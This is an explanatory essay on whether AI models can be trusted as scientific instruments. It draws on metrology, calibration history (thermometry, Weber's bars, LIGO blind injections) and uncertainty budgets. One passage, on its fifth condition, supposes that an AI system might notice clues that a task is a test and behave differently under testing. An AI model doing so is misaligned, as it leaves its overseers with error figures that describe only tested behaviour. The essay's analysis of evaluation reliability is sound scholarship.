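# When Treating AI Models as Scientific Instruments Breaks Down

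## What it means to call something a scientific instrument

A scientific instrument is a device people use to find out things they could not learn, or could not learn precisely enough, with their senses alone. Thermometers, microscopes and telescopes are examples. Scientists, companies and governments now often call artificial intelligence (AI) models scientific instruments too, including models that predict the weather or the shape of a protein, models that answer questions in ordinary prose, and systems that carry out a whole research project. The term is partly a figure of speech, but it also implies that researchers can trust a model's output on the same grounds as they trust a measuring instrument. This position is the instrument view, and we can see its assumptions by asking why anyone should believe the output of each of four devices.

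A chemist puts a thermometer into a beaker and the display shows 37.2 °C. Even if she doesn't know how the sensor works, she can tell a colleague why she believes the reading. The maker compared the thermometer with others of known accuracy, the data sheet gives a tolerance of 0.1 °C, and a second thermometer in the same beaker shows nearly the same temperature.

A biologist gives AlphaFold 2, a model from Google DeepMind, the amino-acid sequence of a protein and gets back a predicted three-dimensional shape. Her reply starts out much like the chemist's, since the model has correctly predicted many shapes that laboratories had found by experiment. But her own protein may be quite unlike those. An ecologist asks a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, whether a warming lake is likely to lose its trout, and gets three fluent paragraphs that already include a conclusion. The language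 model has a track record too, but it is hard to say which part of it covers questions like this one. Finally, a team asks a research agent to find a compound that blocks a certain enzyme. The agent searches the literature, picks candidates, runs simulations and returns a report that names one compound. Anyone who believes the report is trusting dozens of choices that no person made, including which tests to run.

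The US Department of Energy plans to join supercomputers, AI systems and laboratory equipment in one platform. It calls this platform "the world's most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built" in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, published by its laboratory NETL. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Speeding Up Science* that its science programme exists "to build the next great scientific instrument". Researchers at a Stanford conference in May 2026 likened AI to the telescope and the microscope, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (2026). The article adds that AI also helps scientists understand and exploit patterns, while the older instruments only let them see. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a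 narrower comparison by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues. They gave AI three possible roles in science, of which only the first is an instrument in the ordinary sense: a computational microscope, a source of inspiration and an "agent of understanding".

### Readings, standards and errors

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. It defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". For the chemist, that is the temperature of her solution. The solution may be warmer in the middle than at the edge, so the committee asks for a description of the substance and its state as well as the kind of quantity. People often skip this step with AI models. The measurand of a protein predictor could be the protein's shape in a crystal, where laboratories have mostly observed such shapes, or its shape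 in a living cell. An agent's report on a research project may have no single measurand.

A reading is what the device outputs before anyone infers anything from it, such as the 37.2 on a display. The official term is *indication*, and Electropedia's entry *indication* (2001), part of the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, notes that the indicated value "is not necessarily the value of the measurand". The indication and the measurand, which is the quantity being measured, need not even be the same kind of quantity, as JCGM's *4.1 indication* points out. In a mercury thermometer, the length of the column changes, and the printed scale converts that length into a temperature. A scientist may then average several readings to get what JCGM calls a measured value, which usually has less uncertainty than any single reading. Inference comes only after that, when the scientist concludes,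 for example, that the reaction has started.

A standard is an object, signal or case whose true value people already know, at least to within some uncertainty, and against which they can check a device. JCGM's *5.1 measurement standard* gives as examples a one-kilogram mass with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms and a solution with a pH of 7.072 and an uncertainty of 0.006. A protein whose shape a laboratory has determined can serve as a standard for a protein predictor, and a question with an agreed answer can serve as one for a language model. Calibration means comparing a device with standards to establish how its readings relate to known values, and with what uncertainty. These definitions come from the third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*; a draft of the next edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) was open for public comment until July 2026.

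Error is the difference between a reading and the true value:

error = reading − true value

If the thermometer shows 37.2 °C in a bath that is really at 37.0 °C, the error is +0.2 °C. But in ordinary use nobody can calculate the error, because nobody knows the true value. The chemist has to assume that the errors people found earlier, using standards, are a fair guide to the error in her current reading. A device is reliable, for a given range of conditions, when its readings regularly fall within the error its makers or users have stated. For example, a clinical thermometer is reliable for feverish patients but not in an oven.

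### Three kinds of AI system

A specialised predictor, such as AlphaFold 2, is a model trained for one scientific task. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2,600 specialised models, for tasks ranging from protein structures to new materials and weather forecasts. Their output is typically a number, a category or a structure in a fixed format, so this kind of system looks most like an instrument.

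A foundation model is a large model that its makers train once, at great expense, on broad data, and that others use or adapt for many tasks. Language models are the main kind. They learn to estimate the probability of the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That review, *LLMs4All*, discusses science and engineering under the heading "Models as Instruments".

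P(next token | all the tokens before it)

To answer a question, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further for particular tasks, such as following instructions. The output is a continuation of a text, which does not guarantee that it is a true statement about trout.

An agent is an AI system that gets a goal and chooses its own steps, tools and tests. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives two examples. Sakana AI's AI Scientist goes from an initial idea to a draft paper and a simulated review entirely in software, and Google's Co-Scientist has agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and discover algorithms, and identifies how to validate the resulting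 ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

The boundaries are not sharp. Some foundation models handle only biological data and are close to specialised predictors. Most agents are built around a language model and may call a specialised predictor as a tool. An agent's report can therefore contain both a protein structure that deserves the trust people give to a good predictor and a conclusion that has no such support.

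*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) classified the text around some 1.4 million citations of foundation models to separate papers that use a model from those that only mention one. The share of publications that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. The share was highest in linguistics (38%), followed by computer science (19%) and engineering (4.3%). For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy. Image models made up nearly half of the use in 2024, and language models 29%.

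Surveys give much larger numbers. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists and found that nearly half use AI every day. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that recruiting them through online panels may have favoured heavy users.

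Most of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. A survey picks up any use, whereas authors generally cite only the tools that readers need to interpret or repeat the work. Much everyday use also has nothing to do with measurement. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the scientific messages that the average academic in their sample of 1,819 sent to ChatGPT. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports a larger share for data analysis and modelling, at 42% of interactions in a sample from Google's Gemini. A scientist who has a model polish a paragraph is not treating it as a scientific instrument. The instrument view becomes relevant when the output enters the study as evidence, as when a model outlines the cells in an image or sorts ten thousand interview answers into categories.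 For such uses, the 1.5% is a better guide than the 58%, though it is two years old and was rising fast.

### The instrument view as five conditions

Whoever trusts a reading carries over what people learned in cases where they knew the true value to a case where they do not. On the instrument view, this step is sound for an AI model for the same reasons as it is for a thermometer. Those reasons amount to five conditions:

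1. The relation between input and reading is fixed.
2. People can measure the device's errors against standards and state them.
3. The reading is separate from what anyone infers from it.
4. People choose the question and judge the result.
5. The device behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

The first four conditions follow a list of classical assumptions about measurement that the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė drew largely from the philosophers Hasok Chang and Eran Tal. The first assumption in Žliobaitė's *AI in Science: When Measurement Instruments Learn* (2026) is that an instrument implements a fixed and physically grounded mapping from what it detects to the quantity of interest, so that any departure from the mapping counts as error. The corresponding condition above is weaker because it doesn't require physical grounding. Requiring it would rule out by definition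 every model that learns its mapping from data. A predictor can meet the weaker condition once its developers have finished training it.

The importance of a fixed relation is clearest when theories change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) quotes the philosopher Robert Ackermann, who wrote in 1985: "An instrument reads 2 when exposed to some phenomenon." If physicists later replace their theory, the device still reads 2, even if they now interpret the 2 differently or no longer care about it. The history of the microscope supports his point. Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the microscope in a major way when he pointed out the importance of diffraction in how it works. The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that people went on believing the images, partly because microscopists intervene. They stain a cell, expect it to change colour, and see that it does.

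The condition about errors corresponds to Žliobaitė's assumption that people can calibrate instruments and that uncertainty takes stable, familiar forms such as random noise, systematic bias and limited resolution. Scientists can quantify these errors, carry them through a calculation and reduce them by repeating the measurement, all without knowing what the reading is for. A thermometer's tolerance of 0.1 °C is the same for a chemist as for a brewer. A language model's error rate on one set of questions does not transfer so easily to the next user's question.

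Separating the reading from the inference lets people disagree usefully. A colleague can accept the chemist's 37.2 °C and reject her conclusion that the reaction has started. The ecologist's three paragraphs may contain no separate reading to accept, because the output is itself the conclusion. Even in physics, the separation was never complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the historian Peter Galison's study of the search for weak neutral currents, a form of interaction between particles. One detector's original design included a trigger that required a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents do not produce the high-energy muons the trigger was built to catch, so the detector would have missed them. But the experimenters understood the trigger, and they changed it once others had convinced them that the search was important. The condition therefore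 requires that people can find and change a device's assumptions, not that the device has none.

The fourth condition concerns people. In the classical picture Žliobaitė describes, scientists decide which quantities are relevant, how to interpret the results and whether the evidence warrants belief, and they are responsible for those decisions. They can still judge badly. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, once they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value. The condition ensures that an identifiable person decides when to stop testing and that others can see and reopen that decision, whereas an agent that chooses its own tests also decides when to stop.

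The fifth condition is missing from Žliobaitė's list and usually goes unstated, because makers of thermometers never had to think about it. A thermometer in a calibration bath cannot detect that it is being tested. Metrologists do worry about a related problem, that measuring can disturb the thing being measured. A cold thermometer cools a small sample, for example, and JCGM requires a correction in such cases. The fifth condition concerns whether testing alters the device itself. If it did, the error figures would describe only the device's behaviour in tests, and more tests of the same sort would make the figures more precise but no more accurate for use outside tests. This is at least possible for a system that takes in text, because the text of a task can contain clues that the task is a test.

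A device can fail one of these conditions and still deserve trust if there is another good reason to trust it. Galileo could not check his telescope against known moons of Jupiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case to show how results can be evidence of their own validity. A bad lens might produce spurious spots of light, but it is unlikely to produce spots that eclipse one another like the bodies of a small planetary system. It is even less likely to produce spots that obey Kepler's third law, by which the cube of a moon's distance divided by the square of its period is the same for every moon. This pattern was a reason to trust the telescope without a known standard. The instrument view breaks down where a condition fails and nothing replaces it. The answer may still be right, but its user no longer has the kind of reason to believe it that a thermometer's user has.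 Žliobaitė thinks that learned instruments strain the classical conditions in general, because inference becomes part of the measurement, and the philosopher Eamon Duede has questioned whether they should be called instruments at all.

Much of the replacing is currently manual work. Codreanu told Hall that among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. How far checking can go depends on the field. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, wherever it came from, but checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein in a laboratory and testing it in a living system.

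## Calibration against known standards

The instrument view requires that people can measure a device's errors against standards. For a thermometer, this takes two readings and some arithmetic. Suppose the chemist has an old glass thermometer with a slightly misplaced scale. She puts it into melting ice, which is at 0 °C, and it reads 1.2. Then she holds it in the steam above boiling water, which at normal atmospheric pressure is at 100 °C, and it reads 99.0. A rise of 100 true degrees therefore moves the reading by only 97.8, and she can convert any later reading:

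true temperature = (reading − 1.2) × 100 / 97.8

In her beaker the thermometer reads 50.1. Subtracting 1.2 leaves 48.9, which is half of 97.8, so the solution is at 50.0 °C.

The straight line is the simplest of several possible calibration curves in NIST's *Instrument calibration over a regime*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute. Its general form is:

reading = a + b × true value

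The chemist's thermometer has a = 1.2 and b = 0.978. An instrument with a = 0 and b = 1, within measurement error, needs no calibration.

*Calibration* (Soler, Wieber and colleagues, 2013) explains that the official definition of calibration has two steps. People first use standards to find which readings known values produce, and later work back from a new reading to an unknown value. The philosopher Allan Franklin defines calibration more loosely, as "the use of a surrogate signal to standardize an instrument". A surrogate signal is a known signal fed to an apparatus in place of the unknown one it is built to detect. On this definition, astronomers can calibrate a telescope's camera on a star whose properties they know well, even if no standards body has certified it. Soler and colleagues found that other writers had stretched the term further, to economic models, simulations and even the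 people who read instruments. These broader uses leave room for calibrating an AI model. Whether a calibrated model deserves the same trust as a calibrated thermometer depends on what makes calibration work for the thermometer.

### The problem of coordination

The chemist's reading of 50.0 is right only if the liquid in her thermometer expands by the same amount for each degree between ice and steam. She can't check this with her two standards. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by Hasok Chang, compares thermometers that all read exactly 0 in ice and 100 at the boiling point. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

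To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to plot its expansion against the true temperature, and for that they would need a thermometer they already knew to be right. The difficulty is quite general. People want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the length of a column. They need a law that gives X as a function of Y:

X = f(Y)

But they cannot test the form of f without knowing the values of both X and Y. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement (measurement that relies on a law), and other philosophers call it the problem of coordination.

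Even the fixed points were hard to establish. According to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), when the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Steam at a known pressure proved a more dependable standard than the water, which is why the chemist held her thermometer above the surface.

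De Luc also tried to settle which liquid was best for thermometers. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated how warm the mixture should be, and put several thermometers into it. On his scale, with 80 degrees between ice and boiling water, a mixture that should have been at 40.0 gave 38.6 with mercury, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton thought this was unproven, and testing it would again have required a trustworthy thermometer.

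The physicist Ernst Mach held that it makes no sense to ask which fluid really expands evenly until people have chosen one as the standard. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that this makes every change of standard arbitrary. In practice, experiments have led people to adopt better standards.

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault did the experiments for temperature in the 1840s. He did not try to prove that any thermometer was true. Instead he asked whether thermometers of one kind still agree with each other when their maker varies something that ought not to matter, such as the type of glass. The only thing he had to assume about temperature was that an object has just one temperature at a time. These are some of his readings in °C, from NYU's notes:

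| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The two mercury thermometers gave indistinguishable readings at 100 °C. Air thermometers agreed with each other much better overall. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

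This was a good reason to prefer air, but as NYU's notes on the following chapter point out, Regnault had not established that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer filled with another gas he tried differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320 °C. If two kinds of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them.

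Thermometry advanced regardless, through a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. In thermometry, the first standard was the sense of touch. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, recounts how people noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter and built devices based on this. The devices then showed that the feeling was sometimes wrong. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer but is actually colder.

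Regnault used mercury thermometers, the kind he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in his apparatus's thin tubes. This introduced little error, because the tubes held little air and were at temperatures where mercury thermometers were fairly accurate. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, later defined temperature through thermodynamics, without reference to any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* relates that Thomson and James Joule then established that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the new scale. People had therefore been using the right gas for some time before anyone could fully explain why it worked.

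### Calibration as a model of the measuring process

Tal (2017) argues in *Calibration* that to calibrate an instrument is to build and test a model of the whole measuring process, including the object, the instrument and their surroundings. On this account the chemist's formula is already a model, but a very crude one that treats the thermometer as a black box described by two numbers. A richer model would include a term for the expansion of the glass, and could explain the gaps Regnault found as well as record them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a measuring rod that lengthens as it warms. People correct for this with an equation from physics, so they don't need a separate standard for every temperature.

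Tal even holds that calibration does not require standards, although they help keep large networks of instruments consistent. His best-known example is world time. Laboratories compute Coordinated Universal Time without a master clock, by averaging many atomic clocks and giving more weight to those that have agreed better with earlier averages. Isaac wonders whether this is measurement at all, since the length of the second is fixed by definition and there is no unknown value to find. He may be right, but the clocks still need models, because the definition refers to a caesium atom at absolute zero. No laboratory can reach that temperature, so physicists have to calculate the correction.

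A specialised AI predictor normally comes with only the black-box kind of calibration. Its developers know how its outputs compared with known answers. Unlike the physicist with the warming rod, they have no equation for how the error changes as proteins become less like those in the test set. They can fit a curve to past errors, but then they are in the same position as someone who knows how the two mercury thermometers behave only up to 100 °C.

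### The experimenters' regress

Thermometry had one great advantage, which was that everybody could tell a fire from a block of ice before there were any thermometers. The sociologist Harry Collins asked what happens when scientists build a device to detect something that nobody has ever detected. He argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they get caught in a circle, the experimenters' regress. The argument goes like this:

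1. To know whether a result is correct, scientists need to know whether a good apparatus produced it.
2. To know whether an apparatus is good, they need to know whether it gives correct results.
3. When the phenomenon is new, nobody knows beforehand what the correct result is.
4. Calibration does not help, because it assumes that the surrogate signal affects the apparatus in the same way as the real one would.
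5. So the experiment itself cannot settle whether the apparatus is good or the result correct.

If scientists still come to agree, something else must explain their agreement. Collins thinks they negotiate it among themselves, and that careers, interests and the usefulness of a result for future work all play a part.

The first two premises form the circle, and *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) states Collins's view in those terms. They are harmless without the third. Collins studied a physicist named Harrison, who had great trouble getting a new laser to work even though he had built such lasers before. But it was always clear whether the laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. The third premise was false in that case, as it is for a protein predictor whenever a laboratory later determines the protein's shape. It is more likely to be true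 of a research agent that proposes a mechanism no one has thought of.

Where the third premise holds, everything depends on the fourth, and Collins had a case in which physicists fought over exactly that.

### Weber's gravitational waves

At the end of the 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars. A passing wave would make a bar vibrate very slightly, and Weber looked for moments when two bars far apart vibrated at the same time. Six other experiments found no waves.

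A null result like the one Weber's critics reported can mean either that there is no signal or that the apparatus and the analysis cannot detect one. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) raises this problem about null results in general. The critics therefore injected pulses of known energy into their own detectors and could see them in the output. They analysed their data with a linear algorithm, whereas Weber preferred a nonlinear one. When they tried his procedure, they could not find the calibration pulses, and Weber could not detect such pulses either.

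Weber suggested in reply that real gravitational-wave pulses were longer than people expected, and that his algorithm was better at finding long ones. This is an example of the fourth premise, that the surrogate differs from the real signal in a way that matters. Because Weber had said what the difference was, his critics could test it. They searched their data for long pulses and also ran his algorithm on the data, and found nothing with either method. The groups had also exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.

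Franklin lists other problems in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected that he had selected his data in a biased way.

In a 1974 letter in *Physics Today*, critics raised a further objection that did not need a surrogate signal. Weber's coincidences fell within a single interval of a tenth of a second, but a simulation of his detectors and computer algorithm spread them over a longer time, whatever had made the bars vibrate. The critics concluded that the coincidences could not have come from gravitational waves. This is calibration as Tal describes it, since they knew enough about how a bar responds to say that the result was too sharp for the instrument.

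Collins and Franklin draw opposite lessons from this. Collins maintains on his Cardiff University pages that Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept electrostatic calibration, in which an electrical force stands in for the wave. He could also have refused calibrations that used gravity itself, such as a pair of rotating weights near the detector, since these produce the ordinary pull of a nearby mass rather than a wave from a distant source. In Franklin's view, the physicists made a reasoned judgement by weighing good evidence, though they followed no formal rule, such as rejecting a result for four errors but not for three.

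Franklin is more convincing on what happened, I think most readers of the record would agree that Weber's position was bad by 1974.

Refusing every calibration would have weakened the null results of Weber's critics, but it would also have left him with no evidence that his own bars could register a wave of the strength he claimed. Collins is right that logic alone never forced Weber to give in, since he could always have proposed another difference between the pulses and the waves.

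Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical. In most experiments, he says, the surrogate signal is clearly adequate, and where its adequacy is unclear, physicists put considerable effort into establishing it. The two men agree that the quality of a calibration depends on its surrogate, but they disagree about how often the surrogate's adequacy is in doubt and whether evidence can remove that doubt.

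### Other reasons to believe a result

Calibration is only one of the strategies by which, according to Franklin, physicists argue that a result is genuine:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a known phenomenon | A new spectrometer shows the familiar lines of hydrogen |
| Find an artefact that has to be there | A sample in oil also shows the spectrum of the oil |
| Rule out other explanations | Scientists excluded faulty telemetry, lightning and dust before concluding that there were electric discharges in Saturn's rings |
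| Argue from the results themselves | Robert Millikan saw more than a thousand changes of charge on oil drops, each equal to one fixed amount or a small multiple of it |
| Compare with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon | Two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a particle, at about 81 and 80 GeV, and theory predicted 82 |
| Use an apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory | Electron microscopes and radio telescopes |
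| Use statistics | Particle physicists raised their threshold from three standard deviations to four, because they were plotting so many graphs that flukes were likely |

None of these strategies guarantees a correct result, and Franklin says that physicists use as many as they conveniently can. People who use AI models can use most of them. The exception is using an apparatus based on a well-supported theory, because no such theory explains how a large trained network produces a particular output.

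Franklin adds these strategies to two from Hacking, intervention (as with the stained cells) and independent confirmation. Biologists saw the same pattern of small dots, called dense bodies, in cells under ordinary, fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes, among others. These instruments work and fail in different ways, so Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Calling the instruments different does require a theory of light and of microscopes, but the coincidence would still need explaining.

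The argument also applies to numbers. Isaac's example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Physicists obtained similar values from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, the charge of the electron and the blue of the sky. The jiggling used as evidence in the first method was a source of noise in the second. Isaac concludes that we can learn about something fixed in the world from such agreement, so he resists Chang's view that measurements improve only by fitting together better.

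Agreement between methods can be valuable even when each is weak, provided they are weak in different ways. Granados Mateo describes how the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and got about −40 °C from all three. No one had properly validated any of these methods at such low temperatures. By contrast, two mercury thermometers made with the same crystal glass would have agreed with each other at 350 °C, but both would have read about ten degrees above the air thermometer. Language models that share training data may likewise share errors.

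Adjusting an apparatus until it passes is also risky. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for free quarks, which would carry a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size. After he moved the plates of a capacitor further apart, he got only whole-number charges and reported that he had found no quarks. The sociologist Andrew Pickering took this as evidence that experimenters adjust the apparatus and their theories until they support each other. Franklin replied that whole-number charges were well established, so an apparatus that could not reproduce them was not working. That seems right, but Morpurgo had no particle with a known charge of one third to put into the apparatus, so his check covered the familiar cases better than the one he was searching for. Weber's critics had a better check, because they could inject an imitation of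 the signal they hoped to detect.

### Blind injections

Gravitational-wave physicists later made such tests much harder. The LIGO observatory uses lasers to measure minute changes in the distance between mirrors four kilometres apart. For some years a small team was allowed to inject fake signals by secretly moving the mirrors as a passing wave would. Their colleagues knew this might happen, but not whether it had. An injection in 2007 led to eighteen months of debate over whether the evidence was strong enough to report. In September 2010 the detectors picked up what looked like a wave from two merging objects. Hundreds of scientists analysed it for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that this signal had also been injected. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, one of the scientists' first checks was that nobody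 had injected it.

A blind injection tests the people along with the machine. Weber's critics knew when they had injected a pulse and what they ought to see. The LIGO scientists did not know whether a signal had been injected, so they had to decide which disturbances to dismiss, when to stop looking for errors and how confident to be as carefully as they would for a real wave. Blinding is also a way to make sure that behaviour in the test matches behaviour outside it.

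Keeping a test signal secret does not make it an adequate substitute for a real gravitational wave. An actuator produces the test signal by pushing a mirror, whereas a real wave stretches space. Physicists accept the substitute because they can use general relativity to calculate how a wave would change the distance between the mirrors, and then work out which push would have the same effect on the light. However, they can inject only the kinds of wave that somebody has thought of.

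### Surrogates for AI models

The proteins and exam questions used as standards for AI models are also surrogate signals. Anyone who relies on them assumes that what holds for the known cases holds for the others, as the chemist did for temperatures between those of ice and steam.

With the aluminium bars, physicists could list how a calibration pulse might differ from a gravitational wave, such as in energy or length. Weber picked one of these differences, and his critics tested it. Nobody has a comparable list for a trained model. A biologist may consider two proteins similar because they do the same job in the cell, while the network's accuracy depends on something else, such as how many related sequences were in its training data. Developers also choose and adjust models by their scores on known cases, much as Morpurgo adjusted his plates, and test questions sometimes leak into the training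 data.

Calibration is even harder for the ecologist. Suppose her language model correctly answers 95% of a set of textbook questions about freshwater fish. Those questions have agreed answers because somebody has already done the research. She is asking about trout in a lake that no one has studied, where the answer may depend on a cold spring or a new parasite that isn't in any textbook. Before she can use the 95% score to judge the model's answer about the trout, someone has to specify how a test question must resemble hers and how to check that it does.

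## Stating the error of a measurement and of a model's output

Calibration corrects known errors, but some uncertainty always remains, and the chemist needs to tell her colleagues how much. The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM, first published in 1993, gives the international rules for this. Under the corrected text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a measurement result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty. Statisticians and AI developers use their own measures of a model's error, and a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another.

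### Random and systematic error

Suppose the chemist reads her thermometer nine times and gets nine slightly different numbers. Draughts, stirring and her own eyesight push each reading up or down a little, and nobody can predict which way. This is random error. If the readings have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of s = 0.9 °C, then the average of n = 9 readings is more dependable than any one of them:

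uncertainty of the average = s / √n = 0.9 / √9 = 0.3 °C

Systematic error stays the same from one reading to the next. If the scale sits slightly too high on the glass, all nine readings are too low by the same amount, and so is their average. *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) points out that nobody can detect such an error within a single experiment. It shows up only when the same quantity is measured with a different set-up. Correcting it requires outside information, such as a calibration certificate or the equation for how a measuring rod lengthens as it warms.

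### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget is a list of everything that could make a result wrong, with a figure for each item. Bokulich and Parker's *Understanding Data Uncertainty* describes the guide's procedure for drawing one up. The people making the measurement specify the measurand and write an equation that connects it with what they read off. Then they look for every other influence on the result, such as a vague definition of the measurand, an unrepresentative sample, an inexact standard or the habits of the person reading the scale. They correct for the influences they understand well enough and enter the rest in the budget, along with the uncertainty of the corrections.

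The chemist's budget has two lines:

| Source of uncertainty | What she knows | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the readings | Nine readings with s = 0.9 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Leftover error of the thermometer | The certificate puts it within 0.7 °C either way | 0.4 °C |

The second figure is 0.7/√3, which is the standard deviation of a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.7 and +0.7. To combine independent items, she adds their squares and takes the square root:

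u = √(u₁² + u₂²) = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5 °C

The squares come from squaring the sum of two errors, e₁ and e₂, which gives e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂². If the errors are independent and each averages zero, the middle term also averages zero and only the squares remain. If the errors always rose and fell together, the combined uncertainty would be the sum of the two uncertainties, 0.7 °C. The chemist multiplies her combined uncertainty of 0.5 °C by a coverage factor of 2 and reports 50.0 ± 1.0 °C. This interval has about a 95% probability of containing the true value if the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

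Taking 36 readings would cut the random error to 0.15 °C, but the total would fall only to 0.43 °C, and no number of readings could bring it below 0.4 °C. Large AI benchmarks have the same limitation, because adding test questions reduces the random error in a model's score but not the error from a flaw that all the questions share.

### Uncertainty as a state of knowledge

In the chemist's budget, the 0.3 describes how much her result would vary if she repeated her nine readings many times. The 0.4 describes the uncertainty about her thermometer's leftover error, which has one fixed value, perhaps +0.6 or −0.1. On the frequentist view, a probability is the long-run frequency of an outcome, so it makes no sense to give a fixed error a probability distribution. Scientists who held this view had to report a statistical uncertainty and a separate limit for the systematic error, with no agreed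 rule for combining them.

In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures consulted 32 national laboratories. According to JCGM, almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an internationally accepted procedure, but they did not agree on which one. The guide eventually allowed a second kind of probability, which is how strongly a person should believe each possible value given what she knows. On this reading, the 0.4 describes the chemist's knowledge of her thermometer. It is a standard deviation like the 0.3, so she can combine the two.

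The guide also stopped sorting uncertainties into random and systematic, partly because a random error can become systematic. When the chemist calibrated her thermometer in ice and read 1.2, that reading contained some random error. The 1.2 is now part of her conversion formula, so the same error affects all her later temperatures. The guide instead calls an evaluation Type A if it uses the statistics of repeated observations and Type B if it uses anything else, such as a certificate, a handbook or experience.

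Some statisticians complained that the guide added together two incompatible kinds of probability. Many metrologists have since come to treat every component as a degree of belief. De Courtenay and Grégis think this goes too far, because a result that only has to express the experimenter's knowledge rationally no longer has to be correct. They want to keep error and accuracy as aims that guide a community in correcting its results. Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, also keep accuracy alongside uncertainty, but they attribute accuracy to a measuring system and uncertainty to a particular result.

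This division is useful for AI models. Accuracy is a property of a protein predictor, while uncertainty is a property of the shape it predicts for the biologist's protein. She can be wrong about that uncertainty. Bokulich and Parker stress that a small uncertainty, understood as a state of knowledge, does not guarantee a small error, because people may have overlooked a systematic effect.

The official description of measurement allows an AI model to have an uncertainty budget. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) accepts an "experimental or computational process", as long as it involves comparison with a standard and yields an estimate with a stated uncertainty. Estimating each source of uncertainty is the hard part. Žliobaitė notes that separately trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, depending on their training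 data and modelling choices. A developer can estimate part of this variation by training a network several times from different random starting points and comparing the outputs, but has no such procedure for estimating the effect of data that nobody collected. In practice, people mostly skip the budget and check the model's overall stated confidence against known answers.

### Probability calibration

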